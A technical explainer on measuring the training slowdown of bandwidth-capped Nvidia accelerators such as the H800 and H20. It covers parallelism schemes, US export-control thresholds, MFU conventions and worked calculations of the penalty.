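# Measuring the training efficiency penalty of bandwidth-restricted accelerators

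## Which chips are restricted, and what their bandwidth does in training

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a GPU from Nvidia, a TPU from Google or an Ascend from Huawei. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of them working together for weeks, and much of that work is moving data from memory into the chip and from one chip to another. A connection's bandwidth is the rate at which it carries data. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the fastest accelerators to China. Nvidia has responded with versions for the Chinese market that match the originals on most specifications but fall well short on one, which in some versions is the bandwidth between chips.

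The training efficiency penalty of a bandwidth-restricted chip is the extra time a training run takes because of the slower connection, compared with the same run on the full version. The penalty is usually smaller than one would expect from the specification sheet. Halving the speed of a link doubles the time of every transfer over it, but a run spends only part of its time on those transfers, and engineers can often keep the chip computing while the data moves. The remaining delay depends heavily on how they divide the work.

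### How engineers split a training run

In each training step, the model takes in a batch of text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes it forward through a stack of layers. Each layer consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weights, or parameters. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error. A program called the optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights before the next step.

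The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at two bytes each, and the total exceeds a terabyte once gradients and optimizer state are included. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory. Even with unlimited memory, a single H100 running at 40% of its peak arithmetic rate (a ratio known as model FLOPs utilization, or MFU) would take about five centuries to train that model on 15 trillion tokens. Engineers therefore split the job across many chips in four main ways, which large runs combine.

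**Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model and a different share of the batch. Each copy computes different gradients, which the chips must add together before updating the weights. They do this with an all-reduce, an operation in which every chip starts with its own array of numbers and finishes with the sum of all the arrays. In the common ring method, where each chip passes data to its neighbour, each of N chips holding an array of S bytes sends 2 × (N − 1)/N × S bytes, which approaches 2S as N grows. Some systems save memory by storing only a slice of the weights on each chip and fetching the rest when a layer needs them. In its fullest form, this raises the traffic by about half.

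**Tensor parallelism** splits a single layer across several chips. Each chip holds part of the layer's weights and computes a partial result, and the chips must sum these results before the next stage of the calculation can start. The standard scheme needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. These transfer activations, the intermediate results for each token, so the traffic grows with the number of tokens processed, whereas data-parallel traffic depends on the size of the model.

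**Pipeline parallelism** assigns consecutive blocks of layers to different chips. Each chip sends its activations to the next one and, in the backward pass, returns gradients to the one before. These point-to-point transfers are small. The main efficiency loss comes from chips sitting idle at the start and end of each step, while the pipeline fills and drains.

**Expert parallelism** places the experts of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model on different chips. Experts are sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. A small routing network chooses the experts for each token, and the chips then exchange tokens in an all-to-all, an operation in which every chip may send different data to every other. A second all-to-all returns the results, and the backward pass repeats both. If each token's activations are 8,192 two-byte numbers and go to eight experts, the token can generate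 up to 131 KB of outgoing traffic in each MoE layer and as much again on the return. The load is also uneven because the routing depends on the text, and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one.

The volumes differ enormously. Take a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token, which is the shape of Meta's Llama 3 70B, on 512 accelerators. Suppose the engineers use 8-way tensor parallelism, 4 pipeline stages and 16 copies of the model, and each copy processes 32 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. With all the transfers in 16-bit form, a chip in the middle of the pipeline sends roughly the following:

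| Way of splitting | Operation | How often | Data sent per chip per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor, 8 chips | All-reduce of activations | Four times per layer, for every sequence | 600 GB |
| Data, 16 copies | All-reduce of gradients | Once per step | 8 GB |
| Pipeline, 4 stages | Point-to-point | Forward and back, for every sequence | 1 GB |

The harm a slow connection does depends on how much communication can overlap with computation, as well as on the volume of data. Engineers can overlap most of the data-parallel all-reduce, since the gradients of the last layers are ready to send while the chip is still working on the earlier ones. Tensor parallelism allows far less overlap, because the next calculation needs the sum. A slow connection therefore does the most harm under tensor parallelism, which has the largest volume and the least overlap, but it can also do serious harm under expert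 parallelism.

### Three bandwidths and a factor of two

"Bandwidth" can refer to any of three connections in a training cluster.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads and writes its own attached memory. Training accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor and transfers several terabytes a second. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of operations that do little arithmetic on each number, such as the optimizer's update. The large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times, so their speed depends much less on memory bandwidth.

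The scale-up link connects the chips within one server or rack. Nvidia's version is NVLink, which joins eight chips in a typical H100 server. The scale-out network connects servers to each other over InfiniBand or Ethernet and is slower still. In the example above, engineers would keep each tensor-parallel group of eight inside one server and send the 9 GB of data-parallel and pipeline traffic over the network. Experts are harder to place because a large MoE model may spread them over many servers, in which case the all-to-all traffic crosses both the scale-up links and the scale-out network.

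Manufacturers' bandwidth figures for these connections are not directly comparable. Nvidia advertises 900 GB/s for the H100's NVLink, which is the sum of 450 GB/s in each direction. Formulas such as the one for the ring all-reduce count only the bytes a chip sends, so the right divisor is 450. At that rate, the 600 GB of tensor-parallel traffic takes at least 1.3 seconds. Dividing by 900 gives 0.67 seconds, which underestimates the communication time by half. Network suppliers quote bandwidth in one direction, and in bits. Each H100 usually gets one "400 gigabit" adapter, which carries 50 GB/s each way, a ninth of NVLink's bandwidth.

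Memory bandwidth needs no such correction. Reads and writes share the same wires, and the quoted figure is the total for both.

### The chips side by side

The figures below are rated peaks for the versions that plug into multi-chip servers. Those for the A100 and A800 are for the 80 GB models. One TFLOPS is a trillion floating-point operations per second. Nvidia's brochures often list twice the arithmetic rate for these chips, which assumes that half the weights are zero. Training runs seldom use the feature that exploits those zeros, so the table gives the lower rate. The last column divides the arithmetic rate by the one-way link speed to give the number of operations a chip could perform in the time it takes to send one byte.

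| Chip | Peak 16-bit arithmetic (TFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Scale-up link, both directions (GB/s) | Scale-up link, one direction (GB/s) | Operations per byte sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 600 | 300 | 1,040 |
| A800 | 312 | 2.0 | 400 | 200 | 1,560 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 900 | 450 | 2,200 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 400 | 200 | 4,950 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 | 450 | 330 |
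| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 900 | 450 | 2,200 |

The A800 and the H800 are the chips with capped link bandwidth. The H800 has the same 16-bit arithmetic throughput and memory as the H100, but Nvidia cut its scale-up link from 900 to 400 GB/s, so comparing the two chips is close to a natural experiment. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory, trained its V3 model on H800s. The A800 also has a 400 GB/s link, but the cap restricts it much less. Its link is a third slower than the A100's, whereas the H800's is 56% slower than the H100's, and it has less than a third of the H800's arithmetic throughput to keep supplied with data. A penalty estimated on A800s will therefore not carry over to H800s.

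Unlike the H800, the H20 has the full 900 GB/s link. It also has faster memory than the H100, but only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic throughput. Communication should therefore slow it less than any other chip in the table, and a run on H20s may well show high utilization while taking far longer than the same run on as many H100s. Grouping the H20 with the H800 as "cut-down" chips, as people sometimes do, is a mistake when measuring the bandwidth penalty, because the H20's restriction is on arithmetic.

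The H200 is an H100 with faster memory, and it has no caps. This section includes it because the current US rule uses it as a reference point.

### What each export rule limited

These chips have unusual specifications because of how the export rules were worded. Under *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the new control covered a chip only if it met both of the following conditions. The first was an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of 600 GB/s or more over all the chip's inputs and outputs. The second was an arithmetic score of 4,800 or more, calculated by multiplying the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

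The A100 met both thresholds, with a 600 GB/s link and a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia could have avoided the restriction by reducing either one, and it reduced the link speed. The transfer-rate test counted both directions, used the highest figure in the manufacturer's own brochure, and covered every connection except those to volatile memory, so memory bandwidth did not affect whether a chip was restricted. The H800's total was therefore 528 GB/s, including 128 GB/s from its ordinary connection to the host computer. The rule also applied to chips "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a software lock that a buyer could undo would not have exempted a chip.

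A year later, the government dropped link speed from the thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses two other quantities. Total processing performance (TPP) is a revised version of the earlier arithmetic score, and performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The stricter tier covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The density test stops buyers from assembling the same power out of many small chips. In a reply to public comments in the same document, the bureau says it "retains" the transfer-rate parameter, which is confusing because the thresholds include no transfer rate. Officials quoted by Export Compliance Daily also described the new scheme as a "bright line" for chips that exceed either of two parameters, performance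 or density. The A800, with a TPP of 4,992, and the H800, with about 15,800, both exceeded the 4,800 threshold.

In its explanation, the bureau wrote that it had learned that certain chips outside the 2022 control offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. The passage doesn't name the chips, though the A800 and H800 are the obvious candidates, and the document gives no measurement to support the claim. The statement is useful as an official judgement that the link cap had achieved little, but not as an estimate of the penalty, because "nearly" could mean a gap of 3% or 20%.

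The H20 came next, and it falls just below the thresholds for the second, lighter tier of the 2023 rule. That tier began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368 and a chip area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. Its TPP is therefore about 1% below the first threshold, and its density is about 9% below the second. No limit on any kind of bandwidth was in force, so Nvidia had a strong incentive to provide plenty of it.

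In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added controls on "certain high bandwidth memory important for advanced computing", with a threshold of 2 GB/s per square millimetre of the memory package. The controls cover memory sold as a separate component, which Chinese accelerator makers such as Huawei need for their own products. Finished accelerators with memory already attached remained subject to the older performance tests, so the table of Nvidia chips did not change. The new controls affect Chinese chips, whose designers may have to use slower memory or less of it.

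Link speed became a criterion again in April 2025, when the government notified Nvidia that it now required a licence for exports to China of the H20 and of any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof" (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia's disclosure gives no threshold in GB/s, so the closest guide is the H20's specifications, which are 4.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth and a 900 GB/s link. The government's stated concern was use in a supercomputer. Fast memory also matters a great deal for running trained models, because the chip reads large tables of weights to produce each token, and the H20 does this well. Because of the requirement, demand fell and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

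The current threshold dates from 15 January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications to export a chip to China or Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. Previously, the bureau presumed it would refuse such applications. DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory, and HBM is one form of it. *BIS Reverses Course*, a summary by the data-centre contractor Introl, lists the H200 with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, and AMD's MI325X with 20,800 and 6,000 GB/s. Both therefore qualify, though the MI325X does so narrowly.

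This rule sets no limit on a chip's interconnect bandwidth, but the applicant must declare it, and an independent American laboratory must confirm the figure before shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines interconnect bandwidth as the two-way total over all inputs and outputs, excluding connections to other chips in the same package. Any path to DRAM that is not counted in the interconnect figure must be counted in the memory figure, so a maker cannot leave memory traffic out of both.

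Another condition works against capped chips. A product's exports to China and Macau, measured in total TPP, may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers. A model designed only for China has no American shipments, so its export limit is zero. Read literally, the rule lets Nvidia apply to sell the H200 with its full 900 GB/s link but excludes a new China-only chip like the H800.

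Later in the year the government extended the controls to computing rented from abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing remotely to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, equivalent to about 760 H200s, and lists no change to any bandwidth figure. The 6,500 GB/s memory limit therefore remains the only numerical bandwidth test for a finished accelerator. TPP ignores the links between chips, so 760 H800s count as much towards the new threshold as 760 H100s.

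## Choosing the measure and the baseline

The H800's slower link reduces its training speed. The simplest measure of training speed is throughput, the number of tokens each chip processes per second. *HETHUB* (2024), a paper on training with mixed types of chip, calculates it by multiplying the sequence length by the number of sequences in a batch, then dividing by the number of chips and the duration of a step.

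If the full chip processes R_full tokens per second and the capped chip processes R_cap on the same job, then

penalty = R_full / R_cap − 1

The penalty is the extra time the restricted chip needs, as a share of the full chip's time. Some people quote the lost throughput instead, 1 − R_cap / R_full, which is a smaller number. The difference hardly matters for a chip that loses 3% of its throughput, which needs 3.1% more time, but a chip that loses 30% needs 43% more time.

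Time-to-train, chip-hours and cost all follow from throughput. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3 model trained at 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 H800s. At that rate, a trillion tokens takes 3.7 days and 180,000 chip-hours. This costs about $950,000 at $5.28 per chip-hour, the H800 rental price used in *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang et al., 2025). If a faster link raised each chip's throughput by 10%, all three figures would fall by 9%. The percentages would differ if the clusters being compared had different numbers of chips or different chip prices.

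Throughput also reflects slowdowns that a tally of waiting time would miss. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism*, timed a large matrix multiplication at 8.6 milliseconds alone and 9.3 milliseconds during an all-reduce. Almost all of the transfer overlapped with the computation, but it still reduced the computation's throughput by 7.5% because the two compete for the same parts of the chip.

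### Model FLOPs utilization

Training reports often give MFU rather than throughput. For a single chip,

MFU = tokens per second × operations per token / peak operations per second

The usual count of operations per token, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) takes from Google's report on its PaLM model, is

6 × N + 12 × L × d × s

Here N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, d the number of activations per token and s the sequence length. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass needs twice as many operations because it computes gradients for both the weights and the activations, so the total is six operations per parameter per token. In an MoE model, N includes only the active parameters, those the token passes through.

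The second term covers attention, which relates each token to the others in its sequence. For a model of Llama 3 70B's shape with sequences of 8,192 tokens, the first term is 420 billion operations and the second is 64 billion. Language models normally relate each token only to earlier ones, so efficient software skips nearly half of the attention matrix. A "causal" count therefore halves the second term, while a "non-causal" count includes the whole matrix.

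DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, so the first term is 222 billion operations per token. Zhao and colleagues put the total with causal attention at about 250 billion for sequences of 4,096 tokens. Dividing 272.8 billion tokens a day by 86,400 seconds gives 3.16 million tokens per second, or 1,542 per H800. At 250 billion operations per token, each H800 ran at 385 TFLOPS, or 38.9% of its 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOPS.

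Other conventions give quite different percentages for the same run:

| Attention counted | Peak used (TFLOPS) | Achieved rate (TFLOPS) | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 989 (16-bit) | 385 | 38.9% |
| Non-causal | 989 (16-bit) | 432 | 43.7% |
| Causal | 1,978 (8-bit) | 385 | 19.5% |
| Causal | About 1,720 (mixed) | 385 | About 22% |

The 8-bit peak is relevant because DeepSeek used FP8 for much of the arithmetic, an 8-bit number format that the chip handles at twice the 16-bit rate. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek ran most of the matrix multiplications in FP8 but kept higher precision for attention, the output layer and a few other sensitive operations. Because the training mixed precisions, neither the 8-bit nor the 16-bit peak is quite right.

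*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) defines a better denominator for this case, the effective peak. This is the total number of operations divided by the time they would take if each ran at the peak rate for its own format. For DeepSeek-V3, attention and the output layer make up roughly 15% of the operations. If all the rest ran in FP8, the effective peak would be about 1,720 TFLOPS, which gives the last row of the table.

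The standard attention term would also have been wrong for DeepSeek-V3, whose attention mechanism is much wider than the formula assumes. With 61 layers and about 7,000 activations per token, the term comes to 21 billion operations for the whole attention matrix, but the gap between the two published rates, 385 and 432 TFLOPS, implies about 60 billion.

There is no settled convention for which peak to use. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses the peak for the run's precision, while *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) always uses the 16-bit peak. MFU also depends on the averaging period. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady running but 18% when the slow steps after each restart are included, a drop of about a seventh.

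Sometimes the operation count is wrong. Pedersen and colleagues investigated a job on 288 GPUs that reported an MFU of 54%, which made it look like one of the best in the company's clusters. Counters on the chips gave a figure of 26%. The training software had counted operations as if each expert worked on 2,048 numbers per token, but the model first compressed them to 512. With the count corrected, the reported MFU fell to 18%.

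None of this matters when comparing an H800 with an H100 on the same model, provided operations are counted the same way for both. The two chips have the same 16-bit peak, so the operation count and the peak cancel, and the ratio of the MFUs equals the ratio of the throughputs. If one report counts attention causally and the other doesn't, a run like DeepSeek's would show a 12% gap unrelated to the link. The model must also be the same. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), average MFU fell from 35.7% to 22.0% as the number of experts rose from 1 to 32.

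### High utilization with slow training

MFU is a poor guide when the two chips have different peak speeds. Qi and colleagues trained the same 12.1-billion-parameter model on 16 A800s and on 16 H20s, using sequences of 6,144 tokens. The figures below are for their own scheduling method, the fastest they tried on each chip.

| Chip | Chips per tensor-parallel group | Sequences per second | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
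| A800 | 4 | 4.83 | 53.7% |
| A800 | 8 | 3.49 | 38.8% |
| H20 | 2 | 3.79 | 88.8% |
| H20 | 4 | 3.44 | 80.6% |
| H20 | 8 | 2.89 | 67.7% |

Ranking the H20 and the A800 by MFU would put the slower chip first. In groups of four, the H20 has 1.5 times the A800's MFU but trains 29% more slowly. The H20 has less than half the A800's arithmetic throughput and more than twice its link speed, so its arithmetic units are rarely short of data.

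The table also shows the effect of the links. Going from groups of four to groups of eight adds communication and cuts the A800's throughput by 28% but the H20's by only 16%. The H20 reaches 71% of the A800's speed in groups of four and 83% in groups of eight, so the relative speed of two chips depends on how engineers divide the job.

Chips also differ in how much of their rated peak they can reach. The H100's peak is calculated at a clock speed of 1,830 MHz for its matrix units, but Pedersen and colleagues recorded an average of 1,352 MHz during a long matrix multiplication, because the chip slows itself to stay within its power and temperature limits. At that speed it could deliver only 74% of its rated peak, even with perfect software. An H20 reached 93% of its rated peak in one of Qi and colleagues' tests. *LLMQ* (2025) reports the same problem with cheaper chips. On a large matrix multiplication,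 Nvidia's L40S reached only three-quarters of its advertised rate, while the RTX 5060 Ti reached 108%. It takes little work to check for such differences by running a large matrix multiplication on both chips before comparing their MFUs.

Utilization can rise when training slows down if the operation count includes recomputed work. Engineers who run short of memory often discard activations and recompute them during the backward pass. MFU excludes this repeated work, but some older counts include it. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) adds a full extra forward pass, which raises the count from six operations per parameter to eight. In Qi and colleagues' tests, recomputing everything cut throughput from 4.79 to 3.75 sequences per second, a loss of 22%. Counting eight operations per parameter for the slower run and six for the faster one would make the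 slower run's utilization about 4% higher.

A change of number format can have a similar effect. During one run on 6,144 GPUs, engineers at Nvidia temporarily switched from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic to 16-bit only. Pedersen and colleagues found that the number of operations performed per second stayed roughly constant, but MFU rose because the 16-bit peak is lower.

### How fast is an H20?

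Published estimates of the H20's speed range from about a tenth of the full chip's speed to more than all of it. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that export controls on hardware are futile, and write that the H20 offers "only three-quarters of the performance" of an H100. The H20's rated peak of 148 TFLOPS is 15% of the H100's 989 TFLOPS.

For the three-quarters figure, the paper cites a news article by Mujtaba, *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, which reports one result from Geekbench 6, a general-purpose benchmark. The H20 scored 248,992 and the fastest H100 listed scored 352,212, a ratio of 71%. The test runs tasks such as image processing through OpenCL, a general programming interface, and does not use the matrix units that do nearly all the arithmetic in training. Mujtaba described it as a single synthetic test that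 gives only a hint of the chip's performance, but the paper omits this caveat.

The three-quarters figure is close to impossible for training. Even at 100% of its own peak, an H20 could reach three-quarters of an H100's speed only if the H100's MFU were below 20%. Badly tuned jobs run that slowly, but a well-tuned H100 run reaches about 40%. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), for example, cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1.

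At the other extreme, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported that one of the new China-specific chips, identified in the headline as the H20, was over 20% faster than the H100. This is quite plausible, but it refers to inference (running a trained model). Memory bandwidth often limits inference speed, and the H20's memory bandwidth is 19% higher than the H100's.

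Yan and colleagues measured both generation and training on H20s and H800s while studying reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then trains on them. Dividing their published costs per token by the hourly rents gives the chips' relative speeds. An H20 generates text about 95% as fast as an H800 and trains about 11% as fast. The training figure is lower than the ratio of the chips' peak compute speeds, even though the H20 has the faster link. Yan and colleagues mention that training became harder to scale across the larger number of H20s.

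The 11% estimate is probably too low for a well-tuned run. At the 81–93% MFU that Qi and colleagues reached, an H20 delivers 119–137 TFLOPS, or 30–35% of an H100 running at 40% MFU. This probably overstates the H20's relative performance, because it compares a 16-chip test with much larger H100 runs. A range of 10–35% covers both estimates. Most of the shortfall comes from the H20's lower arithmetic throughput, so none of these figures measures a bandwidth penalty.

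### What to compare the capped chip with

The cleanest baseline is the same chip without the bandwidth cap, such as an H100 for an H800, in an otherwise identical cluster. Where no such pair exists, engineers can vary the bandwidth themselves. *Memory and Bandwidth are All You Need for Fully Sharded Data Parallel* (2025) does this for the scale-out network, comparing A100 clusters that link servers at 200 gigabits per second with clusters that link them at 100.

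Comparing equal numbers of two different chips answers a buyer's question about which cluster trains faster, and it mixes the effects of arithmetic, memory and links. Those who want to know what a cap achieves sometimes hold the price or the power constant instead, since a buyer with weak chips can get more of them. In training, Yan and colleagues' H20s come out as follows against the H800:

| Held constant | H20 training speed relative to H800 |
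|---|---|
| Number of chips | 11% |
| Rated power (400 and 700 watts) | 20% |
| Rent ($1.85 and $5.28 an hour) | 32% |

Prices make an unstable baseline because they differ between sources. Ant Group's Ling team, in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), lists a chip with the H100's peak rate at 27.5 yuan an hour and one with almost exactly the H20's at 5.64. That is a ratio of 4.9, compared with 2.9 in Yan and colleagues' prices. With the Ling team's prices and Yan and colleagues' speeds, the H20 would reach 55% of the H800's training speed for the same money. The Ling team itself estimated that training on a trillion tokens cost 6.35 million yuan on the faster chip but only 5.08 million on a lower-specification system, whose chips it did not identify.

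Part of the price gap reflects scarcity, which the export rules help cause. A comparison at equal price therefore mixes the physical effect of a cap with its effect on the market. It also assumes that the buyer can get enough of the cheaper chip. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Chinese accelerators have historically been competitive on cost but available only in smaller quantities.

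Power is the natural baseline for a developer whose electricity supply is fixed. Rated power is only a rough guide, because a chip that is waiting for data may draw less. Estimating the draw from MFU doesn't solve this, because the relationship between MFU and power doesn't hold when data transfer is the bottleneck. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* therefore covers only runs limited by arithmetic. Metering the power directly is safer for a bandwidth-capped chip.

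### Unadapted and adapted penalties

Even with the hardware fixed, the penalty depends on the software and the model. The unadapted penalty is the slowdown when software and a model designed for the full chip run unchanged on the capped one. It measures the cap's immediate effect. The adapted penalty is the slowdown that remains once engineers have had time to tune the software and model for each chip.

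Suppose that a full chip processes 1,000 tokens per second and the capped version processes 700 with the same software. The unadapted penalty is 1,000 / 700 − 1, or 43%. Engineers then rework the software for the capped chip and reach 900. Some of their improvements also help the full chip, which reaches 1,050 with its own tuning. The adapted penalty is 1,050 / 900 − 1, or 17%. Comparing the new 900 with the old 1,000 would give 11%, which is too low because it leaves out the full chip's gains from better software.

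This mistake is easy to make with published results, because people with capped chips often do the most careful tuning. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that Nvidia's own software trained DeepSeek-V3 at 368 TFLOPS per H100, less than the 385 TFLOPS that DeepSeek got from each H800. Comparing these figures directly would give a negative penalty for the H800.

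How engineers split the job across chips is part of the tuning. In Qi and colleagues' tests with sequences of 6,144 tokens, the H20 was fastest in tensor-parallel groups of two, at 3.79 sequences per second. That is 78% of the A800's best result at that length. When both chips use groups of four, the H20 reaches 71% of the A800's speed. But the published A800 results at that length don't include groups of two, so the 78% figure is based on a fuller search of settings for the H20 than for the A800.

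Adaptation can also change the model. DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduces network traffic but also limits the token's choice of experts. After such a change, the model may learn slightly more or less from each token, so tokens per second no longer measures the same thing on both chips. The fair comparison is then the time each chip takes to reach the same loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. The correction may be small, since Zhao and colleagues found that switching from 16-bit to FP8 training changed relative accuracy by less than 0.25% in tests on two smaller models.

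### What an estimate must state

A reader needs the following to check an estimate of the penalty or compare it with another:

- Both chips, with their peak arithmetic rates, memory bandwidth and one-way link speeds, and the number of chips in each cluster.
- The scale-out network, including the bandwidth per chip.
- The model, with its active and total parameters, the sequence length and the batch size.
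- Throughput on each chip in tokens per second, and whether the percentage is extra time or lost throughput.
- For any MFU, the operations per token, the treatment of attention and recomputation, the number formats and the peak used.
- Whether the averages include restarts and other interruptions.
- How engineers split the job on each chip, who tuned the software and for which chip, and hence whether the penalty is unadapted, adapted or something in between.
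- Any difference between the models trained on the two chips and, if there is one, the loss at which the comparison was made.
- The prices or power figures behind any comparison at equal cost or equal power, with their dates.
- The variation between repeated runs. DeepSeek's throughput differed by 0.1% between two network layouts, which Zhao and colleagues put down to normal fluctuation and measurement error.

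## Calculating the cost of slower links by hand

A rough estimate of the penalty needs no cluster, only the chips' specifications and the shape of the model. It starts from the time of one training step:

step time = computation time + exposed communication time

Exposed communication is data transfer during which the chip waits because no computation runs at the same time. The transfer itself takes

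communication time = bytes sent per chip / achieved bandwidth

The bandwidth here is the one-way rate the link reaches in practice. If the software overlaps a share f of the transfer with computation, the exposed communication time is (1 − f) times the total communication time.

A link cap changes only the communication term. Going from the H100's 450 GB/s to the H800's 200 GB/s makes each transfer over the link take 2.25 times as long, so the penalty can't exceed 125%. The penalty would get close to that only if the chips spent almost all their time communicating.

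### How much each chip sends

In the formulas below, d is the model's width (the number of activations per token), N is the number of parameters, and k is the number of experts that process each token. All numbers take two bytes.

| Way of splitting | Bytes sent per chip | Counted per | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor, t chips | 16 × d × (t − 1)/t | Token and layer | Width, batch size |
| Data, c copies | 4 × N/(t × p) × (c − 1)/c | Step | Number of parameters |
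| Pipeline, p stages | 4 × d/t | Token | Width, batch size |
| Expert, e chips | 8 × k × d × (e − 1)/e | Token and MoE layer | Width, batch size, experts chosen |

The tensor-parallel formula applies the ring method to four all-reduces per layer, each of 2 × d bytes per token. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) gives the same formula with an 8 instead of a 16, because it counts values rather than bytes. The ring method moves the least data an all-reduce can. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that each chip must receive at least 2 × (t − 1)/t times the array's size, unless the network itself does some of the adding.

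In pipeline parallelism, every chip in a tensor-parallel group holds the same activations at the end of a stage. Narayanan and colleagues therefore have each chip send only its own share of them to the next server, so the formula divides by t. In expert parallelism, each layer has four all-to-alls, and in each one a chip sends k × d × 2 bytes, minus the fraction that stays on the chip.

Data-parallel traffic rises with the square of the width, because the number of parameters does. The total number of experts affects expert-parallel traffic very little, because each token is still routed to only k of them.

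### One layer on an H100 and an H800

A standard transformer layer of width d = 16,384 has about 12 × d² weights, or 3.2 billion. The forward pass needs two operations per weight for each token. If tensor parallelism splits the layer over eight chips, each chip does 805 million operations per token. At 70% of the 989 TFLOPS peak for matrix arithmetic, this takes 1.16 microseconds.

The forward pass also needs two all-reduces. Each chip sends 57,344 bytes per token in each all-reduce, for a total of 114,688 bytes per token. The backward pass does twice as much arithmetic but sends the same amount of data.

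| Microseconds per token | 450 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Forward computation | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Forward communication | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Backward computation | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Backward communication | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Total with no overlap | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Total with full overlap | 3.49 | 3.49 |

The H800 takes 16% longer with no overlap between communication and computation, and no extra time with full overlap. Counting only the forward pass would give 22%, which is too high because the backward pass has more computation for the same traffic. The calculation leaves out the attention between tokens, which would lower the 16% to about 15% for sequences of 8,192 tokens.

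The same calculation for the A100 and A800 gives a penalty of only 3%, because their arithmetic is slower and the A800's bandwidth cap is milder. Faster arithmetic raises the penalty. If the H100 and H800 did their matrix multiplications in FP8 at twice the speed but still sent 16-bit activations, the penalty would be 28%.

### Width, splitting and overlap

The ratio of communication to computation is proportional to (t − 1)/d. A wider model (larger d) does more arithmetic per byte sent, while a larger group (larger t) gives each chip less arithmetic and slightly more traffic. The penalties below are calculated assuming that communication and computation do not overlap and that arithmetic runs at 70% of peak.

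| Width | 2 chips | 4 chips | 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10% | 25% | 46% |
| 8,192 | 5% | 14% | 28% |
| 16,384 | 3% | 7% | 16% |
| 32,768 | 1% | 4% | 9% |

The obvious response to a capped link is to use smaller tensor-parallel groups. Narayanan and colleagues recommend tensor parallelism across all the chips in a server, with pipeline stages for anything larger, but that advice depends on a fast link inside the server. In *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested smaller groups on Nvidia servers whose links ran at 200 GB/s one way, the same speed as the H800's. For a model with 39 billion parameters and a width of 8,192, groups of four with four pipeline stages were 17% faster than groups of eight with two stages.

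Overlap matters as much as the split. For the layer of width 16,384 on eight chips, the penalty falls as follows:

| Share of communication overlapped on both chips | Penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| A quarter | 12% |
| Half | 9% |
| Three-quarters | 4% |
| All | 0% |

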